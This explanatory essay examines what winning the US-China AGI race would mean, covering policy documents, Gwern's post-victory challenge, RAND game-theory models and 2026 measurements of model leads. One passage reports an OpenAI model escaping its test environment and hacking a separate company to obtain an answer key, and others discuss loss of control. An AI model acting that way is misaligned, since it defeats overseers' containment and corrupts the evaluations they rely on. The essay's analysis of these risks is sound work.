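# What Counts as Winning an AGI Race, and What Happens the Day After

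## The race to AGI and the question its advocates leave open

The AGI race is a competition among a handful of companies, and the two governments that support most of them, to build artificial general intelligence. AGI means AI that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. The same system could prepare a company's tax return and check the load calculations for a bridge. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI in economic terms, as a highly autonomous system that "outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". The essay Keep the Future Human takes that wording as a clue that the prize is a machine that can replace workers one for one in a world economy of about $100 trillion, a substantial share of which goes on labour.

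Most of the competitors are private firms. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, names Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as the largest drivers of AI innovation. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI compete with them. American private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024, while Washington put roughly $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. China's contenders include Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, DeepSeek and Alibaba. Governments also matter because they decide who may buy the best chips and what their armies do with the results. By Segal's figures, the United States had about 75 percent of the world's computing power in clusters of AI chips in May 2025, and China had 15 percent. The gap between the two countries' models is smaller. Chan and Castillo (2026), in *As the world debates the risks of AI*, quote Samm Sacks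 of Johns Hopkins University calling it "narrow and fragile".

Segal writes that many leaders of the top laboratories believe models will keep improving at a predictable rate as developers add data and computing power and make the models larger. If they are right, superintelligence, a step beyond AGI, could arrive in three to five years. Other researchers doubt this, and Segal does not take it for granted.

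### The terms

Superintelligence is AI far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual work. A system would qualify if it designed a working fusion reactor in a week, after physicists had failed for decades, and was as far ahead in law and strategy. President Trump gave the word a second meaning on September 29, 2026, when he ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’* that the new term covers whatever US law already defines as AI, so a program that sorts mail may count as super intelligence in an official American document. The debate about the race uses the older and much more demanding sense.

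A lead is the time a rival would need to reach the capability the leader has now. If a Chinese company can match in July what an American one could do in January, the lead is six months, whatever the difference in their benchmark scores.

A lead may not work in the usual way if AI starts doing the research that produces better AI, because progress would then speed itself up. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. A model invents a better training method, the method yields a better model, and that model invents a still better method. A very fast case is called an intelligence explosion. Daniel Kokotajlo, an author of the scenario *AI 2027*, thinks a great deal depends on whether one happens. In the plan that *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises, superintelligence arrives around 2040 if governments forbid such explosions, and within a few years if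 they don't.

Alignment concerns what an AI is trying to do, and it comes in two kinds. An AI has intent alignment when it reliably tries to do what its operators want. If told to cut a hospital's costs, it looks for savings the managers would accept and doesn't send sick patients home to improve the figures. An AI has value alignment when its own aims are good enough that people could trust it without a human operator's direction. If the managers ordered sick patients sent home, a value-aligned system would refuse, while a system with only intent alignment would comply.

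Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI that is doing something they don't want. Kokotajlo cites the Hugging Face incident as an early, limited case. An OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to break out of its test environment and hacked a separate company in search of the answer key. He thinks a far larger loss of control is more likely than not if the race continues as it is.

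### What the racers say they are racing for

The fullest official account of victory is the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), subtitled "Winning the Race" on its cover. Its signatories, Michael Kratsios, David Sacks and Marco Rubio, describe a race "to achieve global dominance" in AI. They argue that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards and gain the economic and military benefits. They expect a simultaneous industrial revolution, information revolution and renaissance. They want American chips, models and applications to be used as the standard worldwide, and hope to turn today's advantage into "an enduring global alliance" of countries that build on them.

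Most of the rest is a work programme for federal agencies: faster permits for data centres, more electricity, tighter export controls on chips, and tests of new models for security risks. Much of it would be sensible even if nobody were racing. But the plan never uses the words AGI or superintelligence, and it doesn't name any event that would end the race. Its comparison to the space race weakens its case, because the race to the Moon had a finish line. The Americans would still have been first if the Soviets had landed a year after Apollo 11. But if the Americans' goal in the AI race is dominance, they would lose a good deal of it if China built AGI a year after they did.

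The goal of dominance also conflicts with the alliance. In the Center for a New American Security's annotated edition of *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Vivek Chilukuri warns that foreign governments already worry about depending on American cloud companies, and that a public call for dominance gives them another reason to hesitate.

Later statements repeat the aim without defining it. In December 2025 Trump signed an order, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which presumes that leadership in AI will promote American "dominance across many domains". In May 2026 he called off the signing of another order at short notice, saying he did not want to get in the way of the American lead. *Trump Administration Issues Revised AI Executive Order After Abandoned Signing* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody."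 The version he signed on June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with the claim that the United States "continues to lead the world" in AI.

At the United Nations in September, Trump rejected what he called a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026), and promised that America would go on leading "safely and responsibly". Innocent (2026) reports in *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world* that he also said the winner of the race will gain a decisive advantage over the rest of the world. Within two weeks, he had announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay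 Clayton*). This body might one day have to decide what to do with a victory, but these statements do not define what a victory would be.

Part of the problem is that leadership is a rank. The administration says the United States already leads, so winning can only mean staying ahead, and the race starts again every year. A rank doesn't describe what the rival is doing, what weapons it has, or whether it accepts the result.

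China's official aims have a different emphasis but a similar gap. In its 2017 development plan for AI, the State Council set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, which is also a goal about rank. Its "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 concentrated on adoption, with targets for how widely people and industries should be using AI by 2027 and 2030. That fits the judgement in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* that Chinese developers are pursuing other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on the industry and partly because of Beijing's policy. A country can meet an adoption target without deciding what it would do with AGI, or how it would respond if an American company got there first.

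The people outside government who urge America to stay ahead are often more specific. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail* that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive in war as the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who has also called for pacing the technology, argues that a Chinese lead would gravely endanger the world. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds the rest of Amodei's case "more asserted than demonstrated". Bauschard asks which capabilities the lead would be in, how large it would be, and how long it would last. Bauschard also asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination, when factories, energy and alliances also decide wars.

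All of these accounts assume that the state that builds AGI will be able to control it. *Keep the Future Human* makes this assumption explicit. If it is wrong, the country that wins the race may only lose control of AGI before anyone else does.

### Gwern's challenge

The pseudonymous American essayist Gwern Branwen states the gap most sharply in *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* (2024). The argument, as preserved in *Gwern on creating your own AI race and China's fast follower*, begins with the claim that China was in no hurry to build AGI. It would let the Americans spend their money first, then copy what worked and produce it more cheaply, as the Chinese carmaker BYD did with Tesla's idea. In that case America would very probably reach AGI first, because no one else would be racing.

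Gwern grants the advocates this victory and asks what happens next. In this scenario, America builds AGI a year or at most two before China and shows it to the world. Every other government then knows that AGI is possible, learns more each month about how to build it, can steal or imitate the first one, and believes it must act before it is too late. Xi Jinping sees the scale of the mistake, declares a national emergency and starts racing in earnest. China will have its own AGI in about a year. In the meantime, the Americans have millions of AGIs and must decide what to have them do.

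Gwern considers four things America could do if it got AGI first. It could hack Chinese AI projects on a massive scale, doing as much damage as it can short of nuclear war. It could ask the United Nations to ban rival AGIs and approve air strikes on the Chinese mainland. It could share or license the technology to placate China. Or it could do nothing and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10 percent before China's AGIs come into use. The first two are acts of war or close to it, the third gives up what the race was meant to win, and the fourth postpones the problem. Gwern doesn't claim that none of these could work, but demands that advocates pick one and explain why a real government would carry it out when easier stopgaps are always available. An advocate who privately favours the hacking campaign, for example, also has to explain who will be giving the orders by then.

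The historical parallel is the Manhattan Project. Its leaders set out to build the bomb before Hitler did. They continued after it became clear that neither Germany nor Japan had a serious rival project, and their success ensured that the Soviet Union would want a bomb too. The mathematician John von Neumann proposed to keep the American monopoly by attacking Moscow at once. Gwern considers this plan viable in theory, but says no American government was ever going to adopt it.

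This is also why "we'll ask the AGI" fails as an answer. Von Neumann was about as clever an adviser as a government could hope for, and America in 1945 had plenty of ideas but few it was willing to act on. An AGI can describe plans more persuasively and carry them out faster, but that doesn't help if the leader refuses to execute the only plans that would preserve its lead.

A defender of racing can dispute the argument's condition, since an AGI might find an option that isn't on the list, such as a defence that makes the rival's AGI harmless or a treaty that both sides can check. That is possible, but the leader would have to stake the race on that hope before the AGI had found anything. A government also cannot properly judge the strategic reasoning of a system much cleverer than itself, so it would have to trust the system's advice, and whether it can do so is the alignment problem again.

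The challenge assumes that China starts racing only after an American success, which looks dated because by September 2026 Chan and Castillo were describing two countries that both "keep racing". The question still stands and is, if anything, harder, because a rival already at full speed leaves less than a year to answer it. A real intelligence explosion could have the opposite effect, by packing so much progress into the year that the rival never catches up.

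In *Contain and verify the endgame of US-China AI competition*, a former member of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, who spent a good deal of time there on what would happen after America safely reached AGI first, also concludes that being first is not enough. A good outcome for America might require stopping China from ever reaching a certain level of capability, which is a far larger task than winning a race and has no obvious end date.

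### Two tests for an answer

Gwern asks for an end state, meaning the lasting arrangement of power over advanced AI that a strategy aims to reach. A one-year lead doesn't qualify because it is temporary. The serious proposals fall into four groups: one side dominates the rest, a coalition of states governs the technology, rivals hold each other in a standoff, or rivals negotiate a slowdown.

It is fair to ask whether each of these end states would last. An end state is stable if no one able to overturn it would gain by trying, and if it survives accidents, changes of leader and new technology. America's nuclear monopoly failed the first condition because the Soviet Union could end it and stood to gain by doing so, which it did in 1949. A pact that holds only while two particular presidents get along fails the second condition, as does a monopoly on chips if a new training method makes those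 chips unnecessary.

A stable end state can still be a bad one. An AI that had escaped human control and that nobody could dislodge would be stable, for example. The other test is therefore required alignment, which is how well aligned the AI systems would have to be for the arrangement to come about and keep working without disaster. Gwern's options differ on both tests. Sitting back to enjoy the growth requires comparatively little alignment, but it lasts only until the rival catches up. A hacking campaign that kept China from ever catching up might last much longer, but it would mean hurriedly deploying millions of AGIs against foreign computer systems and relying on every one of them to stop when told.

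## What could count as winning

People who talk about winning the AI race mean at least six different things by it. A country might win by building AGI first, by having the best models year after year, or by getting more use out of AI than anyone else. It might win by having the strongest armed forces, or by being able to tell other countries what to do. Or it might win if its people survive the arrival of AGI and remain free. These often go together, so speakers switch between them without noticing, but a government can achieve one without achieving the rest.

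### Where the meanings part

Being first to AGI is the easiest of these to picture, and it may matter least. If an American company passed an agreed test for AGI a week before a Chinese company did, America would have won, but with a lead of only one week. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), argues that with superintelligence, too, there is no threshold at which arriving a week early brings supremacy, and that the size of the gap is what counts. There may also be no agreed test. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), allows for AGI to emerge gradually or out of sight, in which case Washington and Beijing could argue for months about whether anyone had reached it.

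A country can also reach AGI first and then fall behind. Google's researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and published it in 2017. OpenAI, then a small laboratory, used it to overtake Google, as the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) recall in *The AI Race Isn't Real*.

A lead in frontier AI doesn't guarantee an economic lead. According to JPMorganChase, America is betting on the most advanced hardware and the best models, while China's emphasis on adoption favours cheap, "good enough" ones. America could build AGI in January, but its hospitals, insurers and power companies might take five years to approve it and reorganise their work around it. If China got AGI in July and had it running factories by the following summer, China would be getting richer from AGI faster than America, even though America built it first.

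That case is plausible. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND point out in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* that China already leads the world in installing industrial robots and has "dark factories" that run day and night without workers. But the bet on adoption can also fail, for example if AGI can find a drug that even a million copies of a good-enough model would never find.

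Some American officials define winning by adoption abroad instead. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, who signed the White House's action plan and would call it winning if 80 percent of the world used American chips, models and data centres, and losing if 80 percent used Chinese ones. Adoption could be measured, but a country could reach 80 percent with second-rate models if they were cheap enough, even if a rival had a far more important system that it kept to itself.

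Military superiority requires adoption by the armed forces. In testimony to the Senate Intelligence Committee, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2023) warned that a military's ability to field an advanced system first may be very different from its ability to adopt such systems. Britain sent the first tanks into battle in 1916, but in 1940 German armoured divisions drove the British army to Dunkirk. Kahl and Mitre see a similar danger for the Pentagon, which buys slowly and doesn't get early access to the newest models, even though American companies make them.

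Even the strongest army may not be able to dictate terms. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, says AGI could give a country a large advantage in war but wouldn't protect it from an adversary's nuclear weapons. A country with the best drones and cyber weapons could order a nuclear-armed rival to close its data centres, and the rival could refuse. (Bostrom's "decisive strategic advantage" is the extreme case in which nobody can refuse.) A milder goal is to write the rules that others follow. Anthropic imagines one future in which democracies set the norms for AI, and another in which authoritarian governments set them and use the best models for automated repression. Setting norms takes much less power than forcing a rival to obey, but it also achieves less, because a rival can ignore them.

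The last goal is to come through alive and free. According to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, a strategy that RAND published in September 2026 aims in part to ensure that humanity survives the transition to superintelligence "with agency" (Clark, 2026, in *Import AI 473*). A country that came second in every ranking mentioned so far could still achieve this, while the leader could fail because it lost control of its AI or because whoever controlled the AI no longer needed to hold elections. This is also the only one of the six goals that America and China could both reach completely, or both miss. RAND's Frelinger and Mueller (2026) come close to adopting it in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They would put effort into deterring AI-fuelled conflict and making the AI ecosystem more resilient, and they count an all-out race among the dangers.

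### From a better model to a better outcome

In *Artificial Intelligence in Competition*, published by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in September 2026, Andrew Lohn argues that developing and deploying AI is not a sufficient goal, because two more stages have to succeed before anyone gains anything. First, the AI has to provide a specific competitive advantage. Then policymakers need a theory of victory, which is an account of how that advantage produces the outcome they want despite everything the adversary does to prevent it. Lohn is examining an assumption officials tend to make, that the early goals bring the later ones with them, so that the best model leads to the best army and the best army to a favourable peace.

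In cyber operations, for example, an American laboratory might build a model that finds software flaws better than any Chinese model does. For that lead to matter, the armed forces would have to approve the model and get it to people who know how to use it. The flaws it finds would have to give access to important networks before Chinese defenders, with models nearly as good, find and patch them. Somebody would also have to know what the break-in is meant to achieve. Shutting a Chinese port for a day would be impressive, but if the aim was to make Beijing lift a blockade of Taiwan, it might anger Beijing without ending the blockade.

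AI has too many applications to judge one by one, so Lohn considers eight types of competitive advantage, with illustrations from fields such as athletics, chess and finance. Depending on the application, superior AI may be decisive, substantial, negligible or even counterproductive. A chess program that looks much further ahead than a grandmaster will win nearly every game, but the same ability gains nothing at noughts and crosses, where any careful player can force a draw. An advantage can become counterproductive when its owner relies on it too heavily. For example, a commander might trust an AI targeting system after the enemy has learned to feed it decoys. *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* makes the related point that systems that excel in controlled conditions often fail badly when an opponent is trying to make them fail.

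Lohn expects AI to provide only a few decisive advantages, because bottlenecks unrelated to AI will get in the way, adversaries will take countermeasures, and the lead may be too small and brief to be decisive.

A plan can be likely to fail even when each of its steps is likely to succeed. Suppose America has to build the best model, deploy it well, gain a real advantage from it, and use that advantage to bring about the outcome it wanted. If each step has a 70 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier ones have, a number invented for illustration, the chance that all four succeed is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24 percent. Making America certain to build the best model would raise that chance only to about 34 percent.

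A believer in superintelligence would object that the links are not independent. An AI good enough to be far ahead might also be good at getting itself deployed, finding the advantage and planning the victory. If so, the other links would almost certainly hold whenever the first did, and in the extreme case the answer is 70 percent rather than 24. This is a fair objection to the arithmetic, but a government that relied on it would face the alignment problem again.

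For the last link, CSET offers six categories of theory of victory, including cooperation, dominance and denial. Cooperation means pursuing gains that everyone can share. For example, Dutch machines, Taiwanese chips and American models could contribute to a diagnostic system used by hospitals in all three places. Dominance means that the stronger side can enforce its will and the weaker side can do little about it, as when a country threatens to cut off a small neighbour's access to cloud computing unless the neighbour changes its trade policy. Lohn considers dominance the primary American approach, both between countries and between companies. Denial means stopping the adversary from achieving its goals, and Lohn's examples are export controls and the protection of intellectual property. If a chip ban prevents a Chinese laboratory from training a dangerous model, denial has worked even if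 Americans gain no wealth or power from it.

Of these strategies, cooperation can work without any lead, while dominance needs a lead so large that the other side can't counter it. The strategies also conflict. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* warns that denying American chips to China speeds up the search for Chinese replacements. If that search produces a rival chip industry, American dominance becomes harder to keep. The United States is pursuing both dominance and denial, and calling both "winning" hides the conflict between them.

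### Ways of keeping score

Kahl and Mitre address the confusion by dividing the race into five. The first is the race to innovate, which is the race to AGI itself. The second is to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies, and the third is to bring it into the economy while managing the disruption. The fourth is to build the chips, data centres and standards that the rest of the world uses. The fifth is a race to the bottom, in which America and China both cut corners on safety until something terrible happens. Kahl and Mitre think America has a narrow lead in innovation and a far more precarious position in the other four.

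The list is useful for anyone who watches only benchmark scores, but it doesn't explain how to weigh one race against another. If America won on innovation and military use but lost on economic use and world standards, two presidents could disagree about whether it had won overall. The race to the bottom needs to be judged separately, because a country does well in it by staying out, and a disaster there could cancel every other result. Kahl and Mitre recognise this difference and recommend narrow cooperation with China on that race, starting with shared information about AI incidents.

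CNAS lists ways AGI could change the balance of power, rather than separate races as Kahl and Mitre do. It assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and describes five: faster economic growth, influence over what the world reads and hears, new military capabilities, large-scale misalignment or loss of control, and downstream political effects. Any of these could reduce a country's power as well as increase it. For example, if AGI raised output by a tenth but put a fifth of the workforce out of a job, it might leave a government richer but much weaker.

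The report's main conclusion is that building AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance. The AGI would have to do specific valuable tasks at a cost that compares well with the alternatives. A ministry that can hire a good analyst for $60 an hour has little reason to use an AGI that costs $500 an hour to run. CNAS also divides the future into four phases: both states are pursuing AGI, one is about to get it, one has it alone, and both have it. It recommends that America prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China builds it first. Such a plan would be pointless if coming second were final, and if America can steal AGI from China, China can presumably do the same.

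RAND's September strategy, which it calls "Freedom of Action", goes a step further and declines to pick a destination. Clark's summary sets out seven pure strategies that America might follow:

- Dominance, in which America leads and suppresses other countries' AI
- Co-development of safe superintelligence by a consortium that includes China
- Preparedness, which relies on voluntary commitments, testing, incident reports and the ability to recover from accidents
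- A verified worldwide moratorium above set thresholds
- Deterrence, in which America halts its own most advanced work and prevents or destroys everyone else's
- Continuity of society, a last resort in which hardened, self-sufficient settlements keep some people alive and in charge of their own lives
- Acceleration, on the theory that markets will produce safety as a by-product of useful AI

Which of these is best depends on five unknowns: how close the danger is, whether people and advanced AI can coexist stably, whether states can restrain themselves, whether one side can get a decisive strategic advantage, and whether anyone can suppress a rival's AI programme. A moratorium becomes a real option if states can restrain themselves, while deterrence requires being able to suppress a rival's programme. Because of this uncertainty, RAND wants America to spend money now on measures that would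 help in several scenarios, such as safety research, better knowledge of what foreign laboratories can do, tools for verifying agreements, and emergency plans.

This is sensible, and in one respect more honest than the other frameworks, because it names the facts that would change its conclusions. But the options do not stay open indefinitely. A moratorium is easier to negotiate before either side has superintelligence than after, and an early lead is worth little to a government that uses it up deciding what to do. Pursuing some options also makes others harder. If America were visibly building the means to destroy foreign AI programmes, it would find it harder to persuade China to join a consortium. The strategy's two aims, American geopolitical advantage and human survival with agency, could also conflict if slowing down would make survival more likely but lose America its lead. Clark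 thinks the actual American strategy is mostly acceleration, and compares it to spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on brakes, headlights or seatbelts.

### The missing finish line

All these frameworks leave open when the contest would be over, and Arbel and Tokson think it would never be. They describe military AI as a continuing accumulation of dangerous capabilities, with no fixed point at which anyone could stop and be the winner. The only way to win for good, they argue, would be to disable the competitor permanently, by conquering it, by destroying its ability to do AI research and monitoring it indefinitely, or by threatening annihilation credibly enough to keep it subordinate. They don't recommend any of this, but they want politicians who talk about winning to admit that winning would have to mean permanently disabling the competitor.

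Their other argument is that knowledge leaks, so a leader that speeds up tends to speed up its competitors too. Their best example is OpenAI's o1. Researchers had long suspected that a model would do better if it spent more computation reasoning before it answered, but nobody outside OpenAI knew whether this would work on a large scale. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. The secrecy didn't help much, because the release had shown everyone that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which also reasoned before answering. Companies also train their models on the outputs of better ones, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has reported distillation campaigns by three Chinese companies that totaled more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

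Some technologies have leaked much more slowly. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips, where the leaders have stayed ahead for decades. They reply that those leads depend on factories, huge investment and know-how that nobody can write down, whereas ideas about AI spread through papers and researchers who change jobs. But the chips and power stations that companies need to run AI spread less easily than the ideas. The Modern War Institute at West Point concludes that when nobody can monopolise the algorithms, the competition shifts to who has the infrastructure and people to use them, and who can turn a concept into a working capability fastest.

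Ding's history of the Industrial Revolution supports the same shift of attention. In an interview in ChinaTalk's *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, Ding says that people focus too much on cotton textiles, the spectacular new industry of the time. He argues that Britain industrialised faster than France and the Netherlands because iron machine-making and mechanisation spread gradually through its whole economy. Economists call inventions that can transform many industries at once general-purpose technologies. If AI is one of them, reaching AGI first may matter less than spreading AI through the economy, just as building the first good spinning machine mattered less than spreading mechanisation. But the analogy depends on AI spreading about as slowly as iron machinery did, and it is weaker if AI can design better AI, since spinning machines could not improve themselves.

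Recursive self-improvement is the strongest reply to all of this. Suppose an American and a Chinese system both double in capability every six months, and the American one is six months ahead, so it is always twice as good. Now suppose that at a certain level the systems start improving themselves and double every month. By the time the Chinese system reaches that level, six months after the American one, the American system has doubled six more times and is 64 times as good. The lead is still six months, but what America could do with it may have changed completely.

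Arbel and Tokson doubt that this would last, because returns usually diminish as a technology develops, and hardware, industrial capacity and electricity would become bottlenecks, perhaps to China's benefit. They expect competitors to catch up soon after their own systems begin to improve themselves. But if both systems in the example kept doubling every month, the ratio would stay at 64, and China would close the gap only if America's progress slowed first. The disagreement is therefore about when progress slows. If it slows after two or three doublings, the technology would spread to competitors and there would be no finish line, but if it slows only after thirty, the first country to start the process might have time to do something irreversible.

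Even then, Gwern's question of what to do with the lead would remain. Arbel and Tokson concede that superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages. For that case, they stop arguing that the lead would be small and argue instead that nobody knows how to align such a system. They may well be right, but the lack of a known way to align it makes the race dangerous without showing that it can't be won.

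### The prize as a number

Game theorists have to put a value on winning before they can calculate anything, and their results depend heavily on that value. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known early model. Several teams compete to build a powerful AI, and each decides how much care to take. A careless team is more likely to finish first and more likely to cause a disaster if it does. A team scores 1 if it builds a safe AI, 0 if anyone causes a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if a rival builds a safe AI. The modeller chooses the enmity, which measures how much better it is for a team to win than for a rival to build a safe AI. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins and has no reason to cut corners, while a team with an enmity of 1 regards a rival's safe success as no better than a disaster.

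*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, RAND, 2025) assigns an explicit payoff to getting AGI first. In its model, two identical countries simultaneously choose either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first and receives A, while the other receives a smaller amount, B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance drops to x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents the danger of misuse, war or loss of control.

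A country that accelerates while its rival holds back raises its chance of being first from 0.5 to 1 − x. The gain is worth (0.5 − x)(A − B), and the cost is c. If the gain is larger than the cost, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each accelerates whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. If the cost is larger, mutual restraint becomes an equilibrium, meaning that neither country can do better by changing its choice alone.

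This example uses invented values. B stays at 20, c at 10 and x at one quarter, and only the value of winning changes. In the middle column, winning is worth 40, as it might be if it brought a year or so of extra profits. In the right-hand column, it is worth 100, because the countries believe the winner will dominate permanently.

| What the two countries choose | Payoffs if winning is worth 40 | Payoffs if winning is worth 100 |
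|---|---|---|
| Both keep to the baseline | 30 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 25 for the one that accelerates, 15 for the other | 70 for the one that accelerates, 30 for the other |
| Both accelerate | 20 each | 50 each |

When winning is worth 40, a country that breaks away from mutual restraint sees its payoff fall from 30 to 25, so restraint can hold. When winning is worth 100, breaking away raises the payoff from 60 to 70. The rival, which would get 30 by holding back, then accelerates too, and both end up with 50. The technology is equally dangerous in both cases. Only the gap between A and B matters, so fear of losing has the same effect as hope of winning.

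Restraint is never guaranteed, even in the middle column. If a country expects its rival to accelerate, it gets 20 by joining in and 15 by holding back. This is partly because Abraham and colleagues assume that a single racer causes all of the danger and a second adds none. If the second racer instead raised the cost from 10 to 20, then when winning was worth 40, each country would get only 10 if both raced. A country would then do better to hold back even if its rival raced, and mutual restraint would be the only equilibrium. In the right-hand column, both would still race.

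Another assumption favours racing more. The winner receives the whole of A minus a fixed cost for the danger, which counts getting AGI first as winning whether or not the country survives it. But a country that loses control of its AGI doesn't collect the prize. Suppose we replace the fixed cost with a 30 percent chance that accelerating leaves both countries with nothing. Even when winning is worth 100, a country that accelerates alone now expects 56, which is less than the 60 it would get from mutual restraint. With these odds of finishing first, a chance of ruin above one in three makes restraint stable however large the prize is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that linking the cost to the reward could change the strategies.

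They also let the game run over many rounds. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, the countries earn something from ordinary AI. Cooperation is easier while AGI seems far off, because those earnings count for more. If each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives, and the values are those in the right-hand column, a 10 percent chance of AGI in each round makes restraint worthwhile only if a country earns about 1.1 points more per round under mutual restraint than by accelerating alone. At a 50 percent chance, it must earn 10 points more. The threat of retaliation can help if each country can tell when the other is cheating, since each may then hold back for fear of setting off a permanent race.

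*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), also published by RAND, is gloomier. In its basic game, mutual cooperation gives the highest economic growth, yet the two countries still sabotage each other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or pre-emptive strikes makes the competition worse. Repeated rounds help in the other RAND model, which is a good reason not to treat either model as a forecast. In both, a large enough shared danger can make cooperation worthwhile. Law professors Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, go further and conclude that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state, which is true in only one of the table's two columns.

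Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, has taken the opposite view, saying that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. Arbel and Tokson quote this as an example of race thinking. In the RAND model's terms, he is claiming that the prize is bigger than the danger. Hegseth may believe it, but the claim also influences other countries, which choose their pace according to what they think winning is worth. An official who announces that the winner will dominate the world gives the other side a reason to accelerate.

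## How long a lead lasts and when it becomes permanent

The value of winning depends on how long the winner stays ahead. Estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models anywhere from six weeks to eleven months behind the best American ones. Analysts mostly agree about what the models can do, and much of the spread comes from how they measure the gap.

### The gaps in late 2026

A lead is the time a rival will need to catch up, so nobody can measure it directly. Analysts can measure how long ago the leader was at the rival's current level. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls these the forward-looking and backward-looking gaps, respectively. They are equal if both sides progress at the same steady pace. If the leader has just made a jump, the backward-looking gap understates the time the rival will need.

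Nearly all the published figures are backward-looking, including those comparing closed models with open-weight models. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the billions of numbers it learned in training, while a closed model's weights stay on its owner's servers. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) takes an open-weight model's score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis and finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. By this method, the best open-weight model on December 3, 2026, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

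The measured length of a lead depends on which release date is used. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. But Moonshot had been selling access since October 23, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and counting from that day gives a gap of 52 days.

People usually measure the gap between the leading companies in test scores rather than days. In October, Artificial Analysis gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 58 on its main index, Moonshot AI's Kimi 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 53 each. Six weeks later, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), Kimi trailed the top closed models by 11 or 12 points. Anthropic had released a stronger model in the meantime, though Artificial Analysis also occasionally changes the tests in this index. A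 lead among these companies may last only until a competitor's next release.

An overall score can also hide a wider gap in a skill that governments care about. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, put open-weight models four months behind overall in May 2026, but six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives a cyber gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap looks smaller on public tests, perhaps because developers can tune their models to them. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trailed by four to six months on public tests and by eight to ten on private ones.

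The gap between the United States and China overlaps with this one, since the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four or more than 14. Its index estimates how hard each test is and infers a single ability score for each model. The size of the gap depends heavily on the index used. When Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, scaling01 put it about a month and a half behind on Artificial Analysis's index and about five months behind on Epoch's.

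scaling01 estimated that Moonshot would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview about eight and a half months after Mythos launched in April, and that Chinese models as a whole were on trend to take eleven months. Moonshot may have done it sooner. By October, its Kimi K3.1 Pro had outscored Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 rates about level with Mythos, but on an Artificial Analysis index, where Chinese models tend to look closer to the leading models.

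None of these methods can measure a model that its owner keeps private. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview since February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. A Chinese company could be hiding a model too, so the true gap might be larger or smaller than the public one. The scores also don't measure how many copies of a model each side can run, which depends on its chips.

### Why followers catch up, and what holds them back

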